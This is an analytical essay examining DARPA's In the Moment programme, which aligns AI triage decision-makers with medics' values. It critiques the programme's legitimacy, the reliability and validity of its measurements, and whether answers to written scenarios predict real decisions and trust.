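The same is true of triage programs. *ALIGN* describes its baseline's choices as the "implicit biases and preferences of the model". An army that sets no target accepts whatever priorities a company's training process produced. Critics therefore can't defend the baseline merely by saying that it imitates nobody in particular. But every program having some priorities doesn't mean the delegator should choose them. Chan and colleagues, who asked the public how heavily to weigh a car's different mistakes, take no position on using the results in real cars.

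### The programme's ethics advisers

From the start, DARPA made one of the programme's technical areas responsible for legal, moral and ethical expertise (DARPA, 2022). Its members were also to support future Defense Department policy and oversee an "ethical operations process", which DARPA called DevEthOps.

The Institute for Defense Analyses and the University of Maryland laboratory took on this role, and four of their staff (Dave Cotting, Sarah Daly, Lauren Diaz and Ellie Tyler) contributed to DARPA's podcast episode *When Should Machines Decide?* (2024). Questions on the episode's web page include whether it matters that AI systems reflect the morals of trustworthy people, and which characteristics matter most. The page does not summarise the advisers' answers or mention the Geneva Conventions.

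In *ALIGN*, the programme's engineers at Kitware describe some of their own ethical safeguards. They say they log design decisions using a framework that links values to things an observer can check. They warn that an algorithm may inherit biases from its language model, and note that users can swap models to "mitigate or exacerbate" this risk. Their statement covers biases that nobody asked for, but gives no rule for when a developer should refuse a bias that the user requests, such as a high target for affiliation focus.

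### Describing, advising and deciding

How much these objections matter depends on what the army does with the answers. If it only wants to describe how its medics think, it needs an accurate survey. It can report, without approving, that some would leave a badly hurt enemy waiting, and can use the finding to improve their training. But medics would need a promise of confidentiality, because an honest answer might amount to admitting they would break the Convention.

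The army could also use the answers to advise medics. Kitware presents the programme as a way to support human decision-makers, and McVay and colleagues suggest research on whether programs could help people understand the trade-offs between courses of action. A program might show the medic that a choice fits her usual priorities but leaves the more urgent patient waiting. To justify this use, researchers would have to show that medics make better decisions with the advice than without it. A close match between program and medic might be a drawback, since a program that has the same bias as the medic is likely to confirm it, whereas one that follows Article 12 could warn her.

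Letting the answers set a machine's behaviour needs the most justification. The programme's announcement, quoted in Drexel University's *Drexel Joins DARPA Effort to Develop AI Algorithm*, concerns trust in "human off-the-loop decision-making". McVay and colleagues list an "emergency back-up or force multiplier" among possible uses in military medicine, which might also involve a program acting without a medic. The profile would then help determine which patients wait for treatment. The army would need to show that matching the program to this profile is lawful, give a reason for it that patients on either side could accept, and name someone accountable for the result. The medic's approval can't replace any of this, because although she may hand over her own work, she has no right to give up a stranger's claim to equal treatment.

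McVay and colleagues also propose using the method to support patient advocates, so that medical decisions take account of a patient's way of life and treatment priorities. The profile would then be that of the patient, who has to live with the outcome. A pianist who accepts a riskier operation to keep the use of her hand is deciding about her own body, so her preference has an authority that the medic's preference for her comrades lacks.

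## Whether a few questions can measure a person's values

A program based on the pianist's or the medic's priorities will serve them badly if researchers have measured those priorities wrongly. Either of them may have answered so few questions that luck largely decides the score. The questions may also measure something other than what researchers say they measure. Hoyle, Borsboom and Tay (2025), in *Measuring Constructs*, explain that statistical models can deal with random noise, but that statistics alone can't connect a score to the trait it is supposed to represent. That requires a theory of how the trait leads people to answer as they do.

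SoarTech's researchers ran into both problems over the three studies that Cohn and colleagues report.

### From the first study to the null result

The first study tested whether triage answers could distinguish different kinds of decision-makers. With advice from a retired army doctor, the team chose three attributes: willingness to deny or withdraw care, priority on quality of life, and priority on the mission. Ten people, some medical professionals and some laypeople, gave a total of 28 responses to three scenarios. Experts scored the responses on each attribute, and the researchers plotted the scores and looked for clusters.

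Cohn and colleagues conclude that the participants fell into distinct groups, but each point on their plot is one response, not one person. If the experts gave the same scores to the same answer, the responses of two people who chose the same option would land on the same spot, and clusters could appear even if everyone had chosen at random. It would be better evidence if each person's answers kept falling in the same cluster across scenarios, but about three answers per person are hardly enough to show that.

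An internal test followed, with scenarios set in deserts, jungles, cities and submarines. It covered three new attributes: maximization (holding out for the best option), orthodoxy, and sacred values (those a person refuses to trade away). The team gave up single-number targets after this test because even algorithms designed to match perfectly had scored only about 0.3 to 0.5. Using distributions instead spreads the scores out, but random error does too, so the wider spread helps only if the best matches end up at the top.

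The team then ran what it called a dry run. Alignment did not significantly predict trust for either volume of life or quality of life. The 32 participants, who included military medics, emergency physicians, nurses and civilian paramedics, worked through scenarios in text and in virtual reality, with about 12 probes for each attribute.

Cohn and colleagues attribute this to the instrument. They say that 12 probes were too few, that the algorithms needed training on a wider range of situations, and that participants often lacked the information to apply their own priorities. These faults are plausible and could easily hide a real effect. But researchers can find faults in almost any study that disappoints them, so the dry run is at best neutral evidence on whether people trust decision-makers who share their values.

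### How much six or twelve answers can show

Simple arithmetic shows why an accurate profile might need the 30 to 50 probes per scenario that the team first estimated. Take a medic who truly picks the option that saves the most lives 70 per cent of the time. The standard error, which is the typical gap between her true rate and the rate researchers observe, is

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is her true rate and n is the number of probes.

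| Probes | Standard error | Chance that she picks the option half the time or less |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.19 | 26% |
| 12 | 0.13 | 12% |
| 30 | 0.08 | 2% |
| 50 | 0.06 | 0.2% |

With six probes, a medic who clearly leans towards saving the most lives has about a one-in-four chance of appearing to have no such leaning, or even the opposite one. Comparisons between people are also unreliable. If a colleague would choose to save the most lives 40 per cent of the time and both answer six probes, there is about a 21 per cent chance that the colleague will tie with the medic or score higher.

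This error also affects alignment scores. If two medics each have a true rate of 70 per cent, one might pick the option five times out of six and the other three times. The Jensen-Shannon divergence between those results is 0.09 bits, more than the 0.07 bits between people whose true rates are 80 and 50 per cent. Researchers who relied on six answers could therefore judge two medics with the same true rate to be a worse match than two whose rates differ by 30 percentage points.

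These calculations assume that probes are independent draws with the same odds, but real probes are not. A well-designed probe can provide more information than an average one, while a probe that nearly repeats another adds less. SoarTech's probes could also offer five courses of action instead of two. The figures therefore show roughly how large the problem is, but not SoarTech's exact error.

Psychologists describe the same problem in terms of reliability, which Hoyle and colleagues define as the share of the variation in observed scores that comes from true differences between people. If medics' true rates varied around 70 per cent with a standard deviation of 15 points, reliability would be about 0.42 with six probes, 0.59 with 12 and 0.78 with 30. With six probes, more than half of the variation in scores would be noise.

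Noise also hides real relationships, because it multiplies a correlation by the square root of the measure's reliability. Suppose medics who care more about saving the most lives put more trust in an algorithm that does so, and the correlation would be 0.4 if researchers could measure the medics' values perfectly. With 12 probes, the researchers would see a correlation of about 0.31. A study of 32 people who each gave one rating would find a correlation of that size statistically significant only about 40 per cent of the time. SoarTech collected several ratings from each person, which helps, but its dry run could still have missed a real effect.

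### Better results from fewer probes

In the third study, alignment now predicted both trust and delegation for volume of life, though not for quality of life. By this reasoning the results should have been worse, because the team had cut each scenario to six probes. Cohn and colleagues credit the clearer scenarios, particularly the TRISS injury scores, which they say let them use fewer probes.

The TRISS scores might also explain why only one attribute improved. Doctors use TRISS to estimate whether an injured patient will survive, which a medic needs to know to save as many people as possible. It doesn't estimate whether the patient will walk or work again. The scores could therefore have made the probes for volume of life less vague, but not those for quality of life.

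A less flattering explanation is that participants may have simply compared the algorithms' choices with their own. The six probes the team kept were the ones it used in the delegation phase, so participants seem to have judged the algorithms on the same cases they had answered themselves. A medic could make that comparison even if her six answers weren't typical of her. But they would need to be typical to predict whether she would accept the algorithm's next fifty decisions, which an army might want to know. Researchers could test this by measuring her with one set of probes and showing her the algorithm's answers to another.

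The team also began showing participants the options each decision-maker had rejected, and tried a new way of building distributions from a few answers. Because so many things changed at once, nobody can tell which change made the difference.

### Scoring answers against a reference group

The weak result for quality of life led SoarTech to reconsider its scoring. Cohn and colleagues came to think that experts' fixed scores could introduce bias and miss the variety in people's reasoning, so they turned to the calibration method.

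Researchers first use simple trade-offs to measure each reference group member's level of the attribute. They can then estimate a new medic's level by finding the one that would best explain the medic's answers.

Bayes' rule is a standard way to do this kind of reasoning:

P(level | answers) ∝ P(level) × P(answer 1 | level) × P(answer 2 | level) × …

The left side is the probability that the medic has a particular level of the attribute, given her answers. On the right, P(level) is how common that level is, and the other terms are how often people at that level give each of her answers.

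Suppose half of all medics give quality of life a high priority and half give it a low one. On one question, 90 per cent of the high group and 60 per cent of the low group choose to treat the patient likely to recover better. On another, 90 per cent of the high group and 10 per cent of the low group make that choice. A medic chooses the patient likely to recover better on the first question and the other patient on the second. Someone in the high group would give this pair of answers 9 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.1), and someone in the low group 54 per cent of the time (0.6 × 0.9). The probability that the medic belongs to the high group is therefore 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.54), or about 14 per cent.

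If an expert valued the two options in each probe at 1 and 0, the medic's average would be 0.5, in the middle of the scale. Calibration gives a clearer answer because it puts more weight on the probe that separates the groups better. It can get more information from six answers, but it can't make up for answers she never gave.

Experts still have to judge whether the simple trade-offs measure quality of life, and if the trade-offs don't, every score based on them will be wrong in the same way. The intended meaning of a simple trade-off is easier to check because it contains only one conflict. The reference group also has to resemble the people researchers later measure. If civilians favour the healthier patient out of optimism and medics do so because they need soldiers back on duty, the same answer will mean different things in the two groups. Cohn and colleagues do not describe who was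 in their reference group.

### Whether the rescoring removed error

With the calibrated scores, alignment in the third study also predicted trust and delegation for quality of life. This result is worth taking seriously because the method has a rationale independent of it, and a less noisy measure should make real relationships easier to see. The researchers kept the rest of their analysis the same. They also rescored the attribute for which alignment had already predicted trust and delegation, and alignment still predicted both.

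On the other hand, they would have had less reason to question the experts' scores if quality of life had predicted trust the first time. Researchers who can revise an analysis until it succeeds will sometimes succeed by chance. If alignment on quality of life had no bearing on trust, a single test at the usual threshold would still find a link 5 per cent of the time, and five independent tests would find at least one about 23 per cent of the time. Different ways of scoring the same answers are not independent, so the real risk from five of them would be between 5 and 23 per cent.

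SoarTech had many such choices: single numbers or distributions, experts' scores or calibrated ones, and wider or narrower humps in its smoothed curves. Nothing in the paper suggests that the team tried many combinations and reported the best. But the problem arises even if the team tried only two, because it would probably have kept looking if the second had failed.

My guess would be as good as anyone's about how much of the improvement is real, so new data have to decide.

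A preregistered repeat would be the fairest test. Before recruiting anyone, the researchers would publish the probes, the reference group's answer patterns, the formula for the alignment score, the number of participants and the result that would count as success. They would then test new medics and score them by both methods.

If calibrated scores predicted trust for both attributes again, and did so better than the experts' scores, the rescoring probably did remove error. If only the scores for volume of life predicted trust, the result for quality of life probably came from the freedom to choose the analysis. If neither attribute's scores predicted trust, even the third study's original finding would be in doubt. The later results from 64 military medics can't replace this test, because McVay and colleagues measured four other attributes.

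### Who decides what an answer expresses

Even after a successful repeat, researchers wouldn't know whether the score for quality of life measures a concern for quality of life. Psychologists call this a question of construct validity. A construct is a trait that researchers can't observe directly and have to infer from behaviour.

Hu and colleagues relied on the people who wrote the scenarios. They designed the link between each answer and its label to be obvious to anyone who understood the attribute's definition. That makes the labels easier to defend, but a medic may also see that a question is about favouritism and give the answer that makes her look fair. The set also had 21 scenarios for utilitarianism but only three for protocol focus. Three may be enough to check whether a language model follows an instruction, but they are too few to learn much about a person.

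Employers and medical schools have faced similar scoring problems with situational judgement tests, which ask people how they would respond to written scenarios. According to *Measuring Teachers' Social-Emotional Competence* (2020), test designers most often award points for agreeing with experts. The paper's own test scores answers according to a theory of why some responses work better than others, which makes scores easier to interpret. Delegation surveys use cases on which experts disagree, so they can't award points for agreeing with experts and need a theory of what each answer expresses.

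The choice of scoring method can change what a test measures, even when the methods rank people similarly. *Situational Judgment Tests as a method for measuring personality* (2019) compares expert-based and consensus-based scoring of the same answers to a dependability test. The two sets of scores correlated at about 0.80, but the expert scores fitted the idea of a single underlying trait well, while the consensus scores fitted it poorly. The expert scores also correlated at 0.47 with people's descriptions of their own dependability, whereas the consensus scores had only small correlations with such measures.

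In that case the experts' scores were better, the reverse of what SoarTech found. The comparison isn't direct, because calibration doesn't reward people for agreeing with the majority, but it does show that a method based on many people's answers doesn't automatically improve on expert judgement.

The choice of whose answers to base the scoring on sometimes hardly matters. *Integrity situational judgement test for medical school selection* (2018) compares scores based on the answers of trainee family doctors with scores based on the participants' own answers. Across the 116 questions in one version of the test, the average correlation between the two was 0.93, but for individual questions it fell as low as 0.27. A few questions like that do little harm in a test of 116, but in a set of six probes, a single one makes up a sixth of the score.

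Tests that use clinical scenarios can be less reliable. *Developing a Situational Judgement Test to Assess Clinical Judgement* (2024) reports the internal consistency of a test for medical students, which measures how strongly answers to different questions are related. It ranged from 0.19 to 0.84 between groups of students and from 0.39 to 0.85 between scoring methods, where 1 would be perfect. Consistency is hard to achieve partly because each scenario draws on several abilities at once. Triage probes probably have the same problem, since a medic has to judge injuries, risks and obligations before she can act on her priorities.

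### Agreement with other measures

Researchers can also check whether people's probe answers agree with their answers to established questionnaires, such as the ones SoarTech's participants completed. Cohn and colleagues do not report how strongly the two agreed, so readers can't tell whether the probes passed this check.

Research on situational judgement tests suggests that answers to written scenarios will not agree very closely with other measures of the same trait. The correlation of 0.47 for dependability is high compared with those in *Assessing distinguishable social skills in medical admission* (2022), which covers separate tests of agency (roughly, assertiveness) and communion (roughly, warmth and cooperation). The agency test correlated only 0.10 with a personality scale for agency, and the communion test 0.15 with a scale for communion.

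A low correlation doesn't prove that the scenarios are at fault. A medic may take risks with her money but not with her patients, in which case a general questionnaire would be a poor guide to her triage decisions. But the less the answers to the scenarios agree with other measures, the more researchers have to rely on their own interpretation of those answers.

The same study also tested whether the two skills could be told apart. The agency and communion tests had a correlation of −0.17, so they were clearly not measuring the same thing. But the agency test correlated slightly more strongly with the communion scale (−0.14) than with the agency scale, so it was not a good measure of agency.

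SoarTech's two attributes, volume of life and quality of life, may be harder to separate. A patient with moderate injuries is usually more likely than one close to death to survive and to function well afterwards, so a medic who treats him first could score high on either attribute or both. To separate them, researchers would need probes in which the patient more likely to survive faces the worse disability. They could then compare medics who are equally well matched on volume of life, to see whether the match on quality of life adds anything to predictions of trust.

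Whether this matters depends partly on what researchers want from a measure. Hoyle and colleagues contrast realists, who want a score to measure a real attribute, with pragmatists, who judge a score by the predictions and interventions it makes possible. A pragmatist could accept SoarTech's scores, whatever they measured, if they reliably predicted which algorithm a medic would choose.

An army that wanted to restrict an algorithm's priorities would need to know what the score for each value measures. For example, officers might ban high targets for quality of life to protect patients with severe disabilities. If the quality-of-life score mostly reflected a preference for patients who are likely to survive, the ban would change who gets treated first but might do nothing for patients with severe disabilities.

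## Whether answers to written scenarios predict real decisions

Most of the programme's studies use a medic's answers to written scenarios to predict her other on-screen answers, such as how much she trusts a decision-maker. An army would also want to know whether a medic who treats her comrade first in a written scenario would do the same beside a burning vehicle.

A respondent who hands over a decision in a written scenario might not do so in real life. The gap between what people say they would do and what they do when the consequences are real is called hypothetical bias, and it is well known from questions about money. Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto (2015), in *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior*, note that what people say they would pay for public goods is often a poor guide to what they would really pay. Surveys also consistently overestimate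 how many people will vote.

### What text leaves out

A medic reading a written scenario learns that one soldier is bleeding heavily and another is breathing too fast. On a battlefield, she would have to find this out herself, perhaps by cutting through clothing in the dark while engine noise makes her patients hard to hear. Researchers can add a timer to put her under some pressure, but the only consequence of running out of time is an unanswered question.

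Fear probably matters most for the personal safety attribute, because a medic is in no danger when she answers that she would run to a casualty under fire. Bodily effort matters for "search or stay", because a medic who chooses to search with one click may, on the ground, have to climb a hill with a heavy pack after a night without sleep.

People answering a written scenario also face no consequences or blame. A real medic who makes a comrade wait may have to face the comrade's friends, and one who treats him first may have to explain that choice to an investigator. These pressures favour opposite choices, so it is hard to guess how real decisions will differ from written answers.

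If fear makes every medic 20 percentage points less likely to go to a casualty under fire, a survey will overstate everyone's willingness to go. Researchers can correct the figures, and the medics most willing in the survey will still be the most willing in the field. The problem is worse if pressures like fear affect medics differently. Suppose 30 medics out of 100 favour comrades in a survey and 30 favour comrades in the field. The totals match, but if they are not the same 30 medics, the survey may not predict what any particular medic will do. The programme fits algorithms to individuals, so it needs the differences between medics to carry over from the survey to the field. Many studies that compare people's answers with their behaviour check only the averages.

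### Shocks to mice

*Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (Bostyn et al., 2018) compared students' answers to written scenarios with their decisions in a laboratory. Students first read ten dilemmas and rated how appropriate it would be to sacrifice one person to save several. One or two weeks later, 192 of them came individually to a laboratory, where an electroshock machine was connected to two cages, one holding five mice and the other holding one. An experimenter told each student that the five mice would receive a very painful but non-lethal shock in 20 seconds unless the student pressed a button to shock the single mouse instead. The machine never delivered a shock. Another 83 students read a description of the same situation and said whether they would press the button.

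Thirty-four per cent of the students who only imagined the mice said they would not press the button, but only 16 per cent of those in the laboratory did not press it. Bostyn et al. describe earlier findings that point the same way. FeldmanHall and colleagues (2012) found that people were more willing to hurt others for money in a real situation than in an imagined version of it. Patil and colleagues (2014) and Francis and colleagues (2016) found that people were more willing to sacrifice one person for several in virtual reality than in written dilemmas.

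People therefore seem more reluctant to cause harm in written scenarios than in real decisions. The main theory in the field implies the opposite, since it links strong emotion to a refusal to do harm, and a real dilemma should arouse more emotion than a written one. Researchers who used this theory to correct their surveys would have made them worse.

The study's other main finding matters more for delegation surveys. Students' scores on the ten dilemmas predicted what they said they would do with imaginary mice, but did not significantly predict what they did with live ones. Students who had favoured saving the greater number in the dilemmas did report less doubt and discomfort about their decision, and if they pressed the button, they did so sooner.

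Bostyn et al. conclude that hypothetical dilemmas have little value for predicting behaviour, but their data support only a weaker conclusion. Each one-unit rise in a student's score multiplied the odds of pressing the button by 2.14 in the imagined version and by 1.35 in the real one. Calculated from the reported statistics, the margin of error around the second figure runs from about 0.7 to 2.7. That range includes both 1, which would mean no link, and 2.14, so the study can't rule out that the scores predicted real choices as well as they predicted imagined ones.

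The real choice was also harder to predict for reasons unrelated to its being real. Students answered the question about imaginary mice straight after the ten dilemmas, whereas those in the laboratory had at least a week to change their minds, as Boerstler and colleagues' participants often did between sessions. Each laboratory student also made only one decision, which can easily fail to show a tendency that would be obvious over fifty, and 84 per cent of them made the same one.

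The students in Bostyn et al.'s study may not have fully believed in the shocks either. Afterwards they said they had been, on average, 55 per cent sure that no shock would come. Only 12 had been completely sure, and leaving them out did not change the results, but many of the others may still have doubted that the choice was real. In *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*, Colman, Gold and Pulford point out that the study was not the first of its kind, and that it had changed the victims to mice and the harm to electric shock.

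Medics may predict their own decisions better than students do. Bostyn et al. suggest that people misjudge these dilemmas partly because they have never faced one, but experienced medics have had to make some patients wait.

### Votes on Swiss citizenship

The strongest evidence for written scenarios comes from Switzerland, where some municipalities voted until 2003 on whether individual foreign residents could become citizens. Voters received a leaflet describing each applicant's age, sex, origin, education, language skills and integration, then voted in secret. Hainmueller and colleagues compared the results with a 2014 survey of 1,979 citizens from the same municipalities, who each completed ten tasks about invented applicants.

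In the real votes, applicants from Turkey and the former Yugoslavia were about 15 to 19 percentage points more likely to be rejected than similar applicants from the Netherlands. Most other features had little effect. The researchers tested five survey formats to see which best matched this pattern, and later gave one of the five to students and staff at a university in Zurich. In the table, an error is the difference between a feature's effect in the survey and its effect in the votes.

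| Format | Average error | Largest error | People who accepted every applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two applicants side by side in a table | 2 points | 9 points | 56% |
| Two applicants described in paragraphs | 3 points | 15 points | 63% |
| Two applicants in a table, forced choice of one | 4 points | 21 points | Not possible |
| One applicant described in a paragraph | 4 points | 17 points | 72% |
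| One applicant in a table | 5 points | 19 points | 70% |
| Forced choice, university sample | 7 points | 28 points | Not possible |

The best format, which asked people to compare two applicants, reproduced the penalty for Turkish and Yugoslav applicants almost exactly. The single-paragraph format looked most like the real leaflet but showed no clear penalty. Hainmueller and colleagues think the comparison made people pay more attention. People comparing two applicants spent about 60 per cent more time on the tasks, without complaining more about the survey's length, and fewer of them accepted everyone. Accepting everyone reveals no preference between applicants, so such answers pull every estimated effect towards zero.

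Forcing people to choose made the results worse. The largest error in the forced choices was to exaggerate how much voters favoured applicants born in Switzerland. Even if the programme's probes correctly identify which considerations matter to a medic, they may overstate how much she cares about loyalty or blame, as Bigman and Gray's forced choices overstated how much people cared about gender.

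The university sample's answers predicted real decisions worst, and showed no penalty for Turkish or Yugoslav applicants. This supports the programme's decision to recruit medics, since a survey of students might reveal little about how medics behave.

Even the best format predicted that voters would reject only 21 per cent of the actual applicants, when they had rejected 37 per cent. The researchers could also compare only averages, because the ballots were secret and nobody could check whether a particular voter had done what she later said she would do.

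A citizenship vote is also unusually similar to a survey, because the voter reads a short description and marks a paper, and the result affects someone else. Written answers that predict these votes may still fail to predict what a medic does under fire.

### Employers who answered twice

In the German study *Factorial Survey Experiments to Predict Real-World Behavior*, Forster and Neugebauer (2024) tried to make the survey and the real decision as similar as possible, but the survey predicted real decisions much less well. They sent 3,002 fictitious applications to employers advertising apprenticeships. Eight weeks later, they asked the same employers to judge nearly identical applicants in a survey that included cover letters, CVs and school certificates. The 480 employers who finished it did not know about the earlier application.

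In reality, applicants with Turkish names were 7 percentage points less likely to get an invitation than applicants with German names, but this difference disappeared in the survey. Employers may have been embarrassed to reveal ethnic discrimination, which is illegal, but the survey results were also wrong about education, which employers can openly take into account. Applicants who had dropped out of university did 5 points worse than other school-leavers in the survey. In reality they did about 3 points better, though that difference could be due to chance.

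Forster and Neugebauer then looked for respondents whose answers might be more reliable. The results were no better among employers who were less inclined to give socially approved answers, or among those who spent longer on each applicant. They also didn't improve when the researchers compared only employers who took part in both halves of the study.

Inattention may explain part of the difference from the Swiss result. The researchers counted an unanswered application as a rejection, but a busy recruiter can neglect an application without deciding against the applicant. In the survey, recruiters had to judge every applicant. A medic might likewise turn first towards a voice she knows, without weighing loyalty against need. A written probe would miss this because it presents both patients and asks her to choose between them.

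### Predicting one person at a time

Health researchers often use discrete-choice experiments, in which people choose between options with varying features and a model estimates how much each feature matters to them. Zhang, Anh Ho and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction accuracy of discrete choice experiments in health-related research*, note that these experiments increasingly inform the design of health products and services. Wrong predictions could lead a health service to plan for more patients than it gets.

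A delegation survey needs answers that predict each individual's real decision. Lambooij, Harmsen and colleagues (2015) tested this kind of prediction in *Consistency between stated and revealed preferences*. They asked Dutch parents of newborns to choose between pairs of scenarios for hepatitis B vaccination, and used the answers to predict whether each parent would accept the vaccine. They then offered it to parents who had agreed to a follow-up study and checked the national records for 247 of them.

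| Prediction from the survey | Refused the vaccine | Accepted the vaccine |
|---|---|---|
| Would refuse | 6 | 17 |
| Would accept | 33 | 191 |

The predictions were right for 197 parents, or 80 per cent. But 84 per cent of parents accepted the vaccine, so predicting that all of them would, without surveying them, would have been more accurate. Only 6 of the 23 parents the model expected to refuse did so. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.09.

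The model may have failed because four choice questions per parent gave it too little information, and not because parents behaved differently when the choice was real. But the pattern is common. Across six health studies published by 2015, choice experiments correctly predicted the decisions of about 88 per cent of the people who later took up an option, but only 34 per cent of those who did not.

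The same thing could happen in triage. Suppose medics treat the worse-hurt patient first in 84 per cent of real cases. A program that always predicted this would be right 84 per cent of the time without any information about the medics' values. A profile of a medic's values is useful only if it helps predict the other 16 per cent of cases, when a medic puts loyalty, blame or her own safety ahead of medical need.

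### The programme's virtual-reality test

In the Moment has tested whether its profiles predict behaviour outside written scenarios. McVay and colleagues put participants through an "open world" triage simulation in virtual reality, which constrained their choices less than the probes did. In such a simulation, researchers can record what a medic does first and whether she walks past a patient or turns back, without giving her a list of options that reveals what the question is about.

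According to the slides, the attribute assessments predicted the order in which participants treated patients, their evacuation decisions, how they tagged patients, effects of proximity, and how they responded when the researchers introduced a threat. Tags normally show how urgently each casualty needs care. The slides do not define the proximity effects, which might concern how close a medic stayed to certain patients or whether she treated the nearest one first.

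This is the programme's most relevant evidence on real behaviour, and the five results are more persuasive together than any one would be alone. But the slides omit the effect sizes, the number of participants in this test and which attribute predicted which behaviour. If all 64 medics from the trust study took part, a correlation of about 0.25 would have been statistically significant, yet it would account for only 6 per cent of the variation in their behaviour. "Predicts" could therefore mean anything from reliably identifying who will run towards gunfire to guessing slightly better than chance.

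A medic who has just answered a series of questions about comrades and strangers may guess what the simulation is for and try to act consistently with those answers. The British trial also used desktop scenarios before virtual reality. To test whether a wish to be consistent explains the results, researchers could leave a month between the two, or have half the medics do the simulation first. If the profiles predicted behaviour equally well regardless of the delay or order, that explanation would be unlikely.

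There is some evidence that virtual reality can substitute for real decisions. Experiments cited by Bostyn et al. found that it made people more willing to sacrifice one for several, and live mice had the same effect. But a medic wearing a headset doesn't have to carry anyone, and she knows that nobody will die. US Army researchers acknowledge in *Methods for eliciting and measuring behavioral and physiological consequences of stress* that stress and uncertainty are hard to produce reliably in a laboratory. A simulation is therefore probably a better test of where medics direct their attention than of what they do when frightened.

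### From immersive to salient scenarios

SoarTech made its scenarios less immersive after its second study, in which participants had too little information to apply their own priorities. Cohn and colleagues describe the change as a move "from 'immersive' to 'salient'". An immersive scenario tries to recreate the confusion of a real incident, while a salient one makes the conflict between two considerations easy to see. SoarTech added severity scores in the third study to make that conflict clearer.

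The change makes sense if the aim is to measure values, because clear information about injuries makes it easier to distinguish a medic's values from her failure to notice something. The Swiss study also suggests that researchers gain more by getting people to pay attention to a comparison than by making it look like the real decision.

But a clear scenario gives the medic information that she would lack in the field. Suppose again that she treats a comrade first unless the delay would lower the stranger's chance of survival by more than 10 percentage points, and that in one case the true figure is 5. If a scenario gives that figure, she always treats the comrade first. In the field she has to estimate it, and if her estimates have a standard deviation of 10 points around the true figure, she will put it above 10 about 31 per cent of the time and treat the stranger first. Her profile would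 be accurate but would still predict the wrong choice in almost a third of such cases.

Whether this is a fault depends on what the army wants from the program. If the army wants to predict what the medic will do, the program has to account for her mistakes. If it wants a program that acts on her priorities with better information than she has, there is no point in copying her mistakes, and the salient scenario is the better guide. The designers would still need to know that the 10-point limit reflects her actual priorities, because she may say 10 when she reads about a stranger and then find that she can't leave him when he is calling for help.

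Researchers can measure a medic's priorities in clear scenarios and then test whether the results predict what she does in confusing ones, as McVay and colleagues did with virtual reality. If the results predicted her decisions poorly, researchers could not tell from that alone whether her priorities had changed or she had misjudged the injuries, so they would also need to record what she noticed and believed about each patient.

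### Exercises and past incidents

Field exercises could add much of what a headset leaves out. Actors can play casualties, and medics can work while tired, carrying heavy equipment and watched by colleagues. Because researchers know how badly each actor is supposed to be hurt, they can make a stranger and a comrade equally urgent. They could check the predictions from each medic's profile against video of the exercise. Over several exercises, they could see whether the medics who favour comrades most on paper also do so most often in the field. Exercises would reduce hypothetical bias but not remove it, because nobody's life would depend on the choice.

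Past incidents do have real consequences, but they are much harder to interpret. Hainmueller and colleagues could use the Swiss votes as a benchmark because they knew what the leaflets had told voters about each applicant. A hospital or battlefield record may show that a medic treated her comrade first but omit that he was closer, or that she couldn't see the stranger. Medics may also write their records afterwards, when they have reason to justify what they did. And one medic may face only a few incidents in which medical need did not settle the order of treatment, too few to compare with her profile.

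Such records would be more useful for groups. If medics with a high affiliation focus treated comrades sooner across hundreds of incidents, after allowing for injuries and distance, the attribute would have some connection with real behaviour. Researchers would need to profile the medics before the incidents, because a medic who has had to choose between two dying men may answer differently afterwards.

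Researchers could also show medics a recording of their own choices in an exercise and ask which ones they would want a program to repeat. Suppose a medic wrote that she would treat a stranger before her comrade, but ran to her comrade when the shooting began. She might say her written answer was naive and loyalty matters more to her than she had realised. Or she might say she panicked. A program that copied her behaviour would serve her well in the first case and badly in the second, although the recording would look the same in both.

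## What choosing a decision-maker says about trust in machines

Even if a medic's written answers predicted exactly what she would do under fire, they would not show why she picked one decision-maker over another. The programme's researchers think she picks the one that shares her values. But she may have picked it only because it gave the same answers as she did, and she might have picked neither if the survey had let her keep the decision.

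### Agreeing with an answer

In a pilot study of 263 civilians with no triage training, Smith and colleagues tested whether people trust a decision-maker more when it agrees with them. Each participant chose which of two casualties to treat, then saw what a "synthetic" decision-maker had done in a second scenario that posed the same conflict. The researchers counted the decision-maker as aligned if it chose as the participant had. They used four such pairs of scenarios. In one pair, the first casualty in both scenarios was a child who would have a better quality of life after treatment, but the researchers changed the child's gender, the injury and its cause so that people would not immediately recognise the choice.

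Participants had 1.87 times the odds of giving a decision-maker a higher trust rating when it made the same choice as they did, a result that would be unlikely if agreement made no difference (p = .02). For example, if 40 per cent of people would call a decision-maker trustworthy after it chose differently from them, about 55 per cent would do so after it chose the same.

People without expertise therefore seem to trust a decision-maker more when it agrees with them, but it is much less clear that they trust it for sharing their values. A participant may treat the child first because she thinks the young should have priority, while the decision-maker does so because the child's wound looks worse. Agreement can also happen by chance, since a decision-maker that tossed a coin between two options would agree with her half the time. If one that shared her priority would agree with her 80 per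 cent of the time, and she initially considers both kinds equally likely, a single match should raise her confidence that it shares her priority only to 62 per cent. Four matches in a row would raise it to 87 per cent.

The ratings are also a problem. Participants responded to statements about the decision-maker's trustworthiness and about how well it matched their own approach. A participant who had just seen it make the same choice she did could agree that it decides as she does without wanting it to make decisions about patients.

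Smith and colleagues also randomly assigned participants to see the decision-maker's reasons automatically, to have to press a button to see them, or to get no reasons. The table shows the odds of a higher trust rating relative to participants who disagreed with the decision-maker and had the button.

| Explanation | Decision-maker chose differently | Decision-maker chose the same |
|---|---|---|
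| Behind a button | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| Shown automatically | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| None | 0.6 | 1.7 |

Among people who disagreed with the decision-maker, the odds when explanations were withheld were 0.64 times the odds with the button. A difference at least that large would occur about one time in ten even if explanations had no effect (p = .10), but Smith and colleagues treat it as support for their hypothesis that explanations increase trust.

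They also conclude that explanations helped most when participants already agreed with the decision-maker, but their estimates show a larger effect among people who disagreed. Showing an explanation instead of none multiplied the odds by about 1.5 among people who disagreed and by 1.1 among people who agreed. Neither test of whether the effect of explanations depended on agreement was close to significant (p = .36 and .89), so there is no good reason to believe either pattern.

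### Agreeing with the reasons

SoarTech's participants saw decisions without explanations, so they had to guess at the reasons. Two programs might both treat a comrade before a stranger, one because it favours comrades and the other because the comrade is nearer. The medic would discover the difference only when the stranger was nearer.

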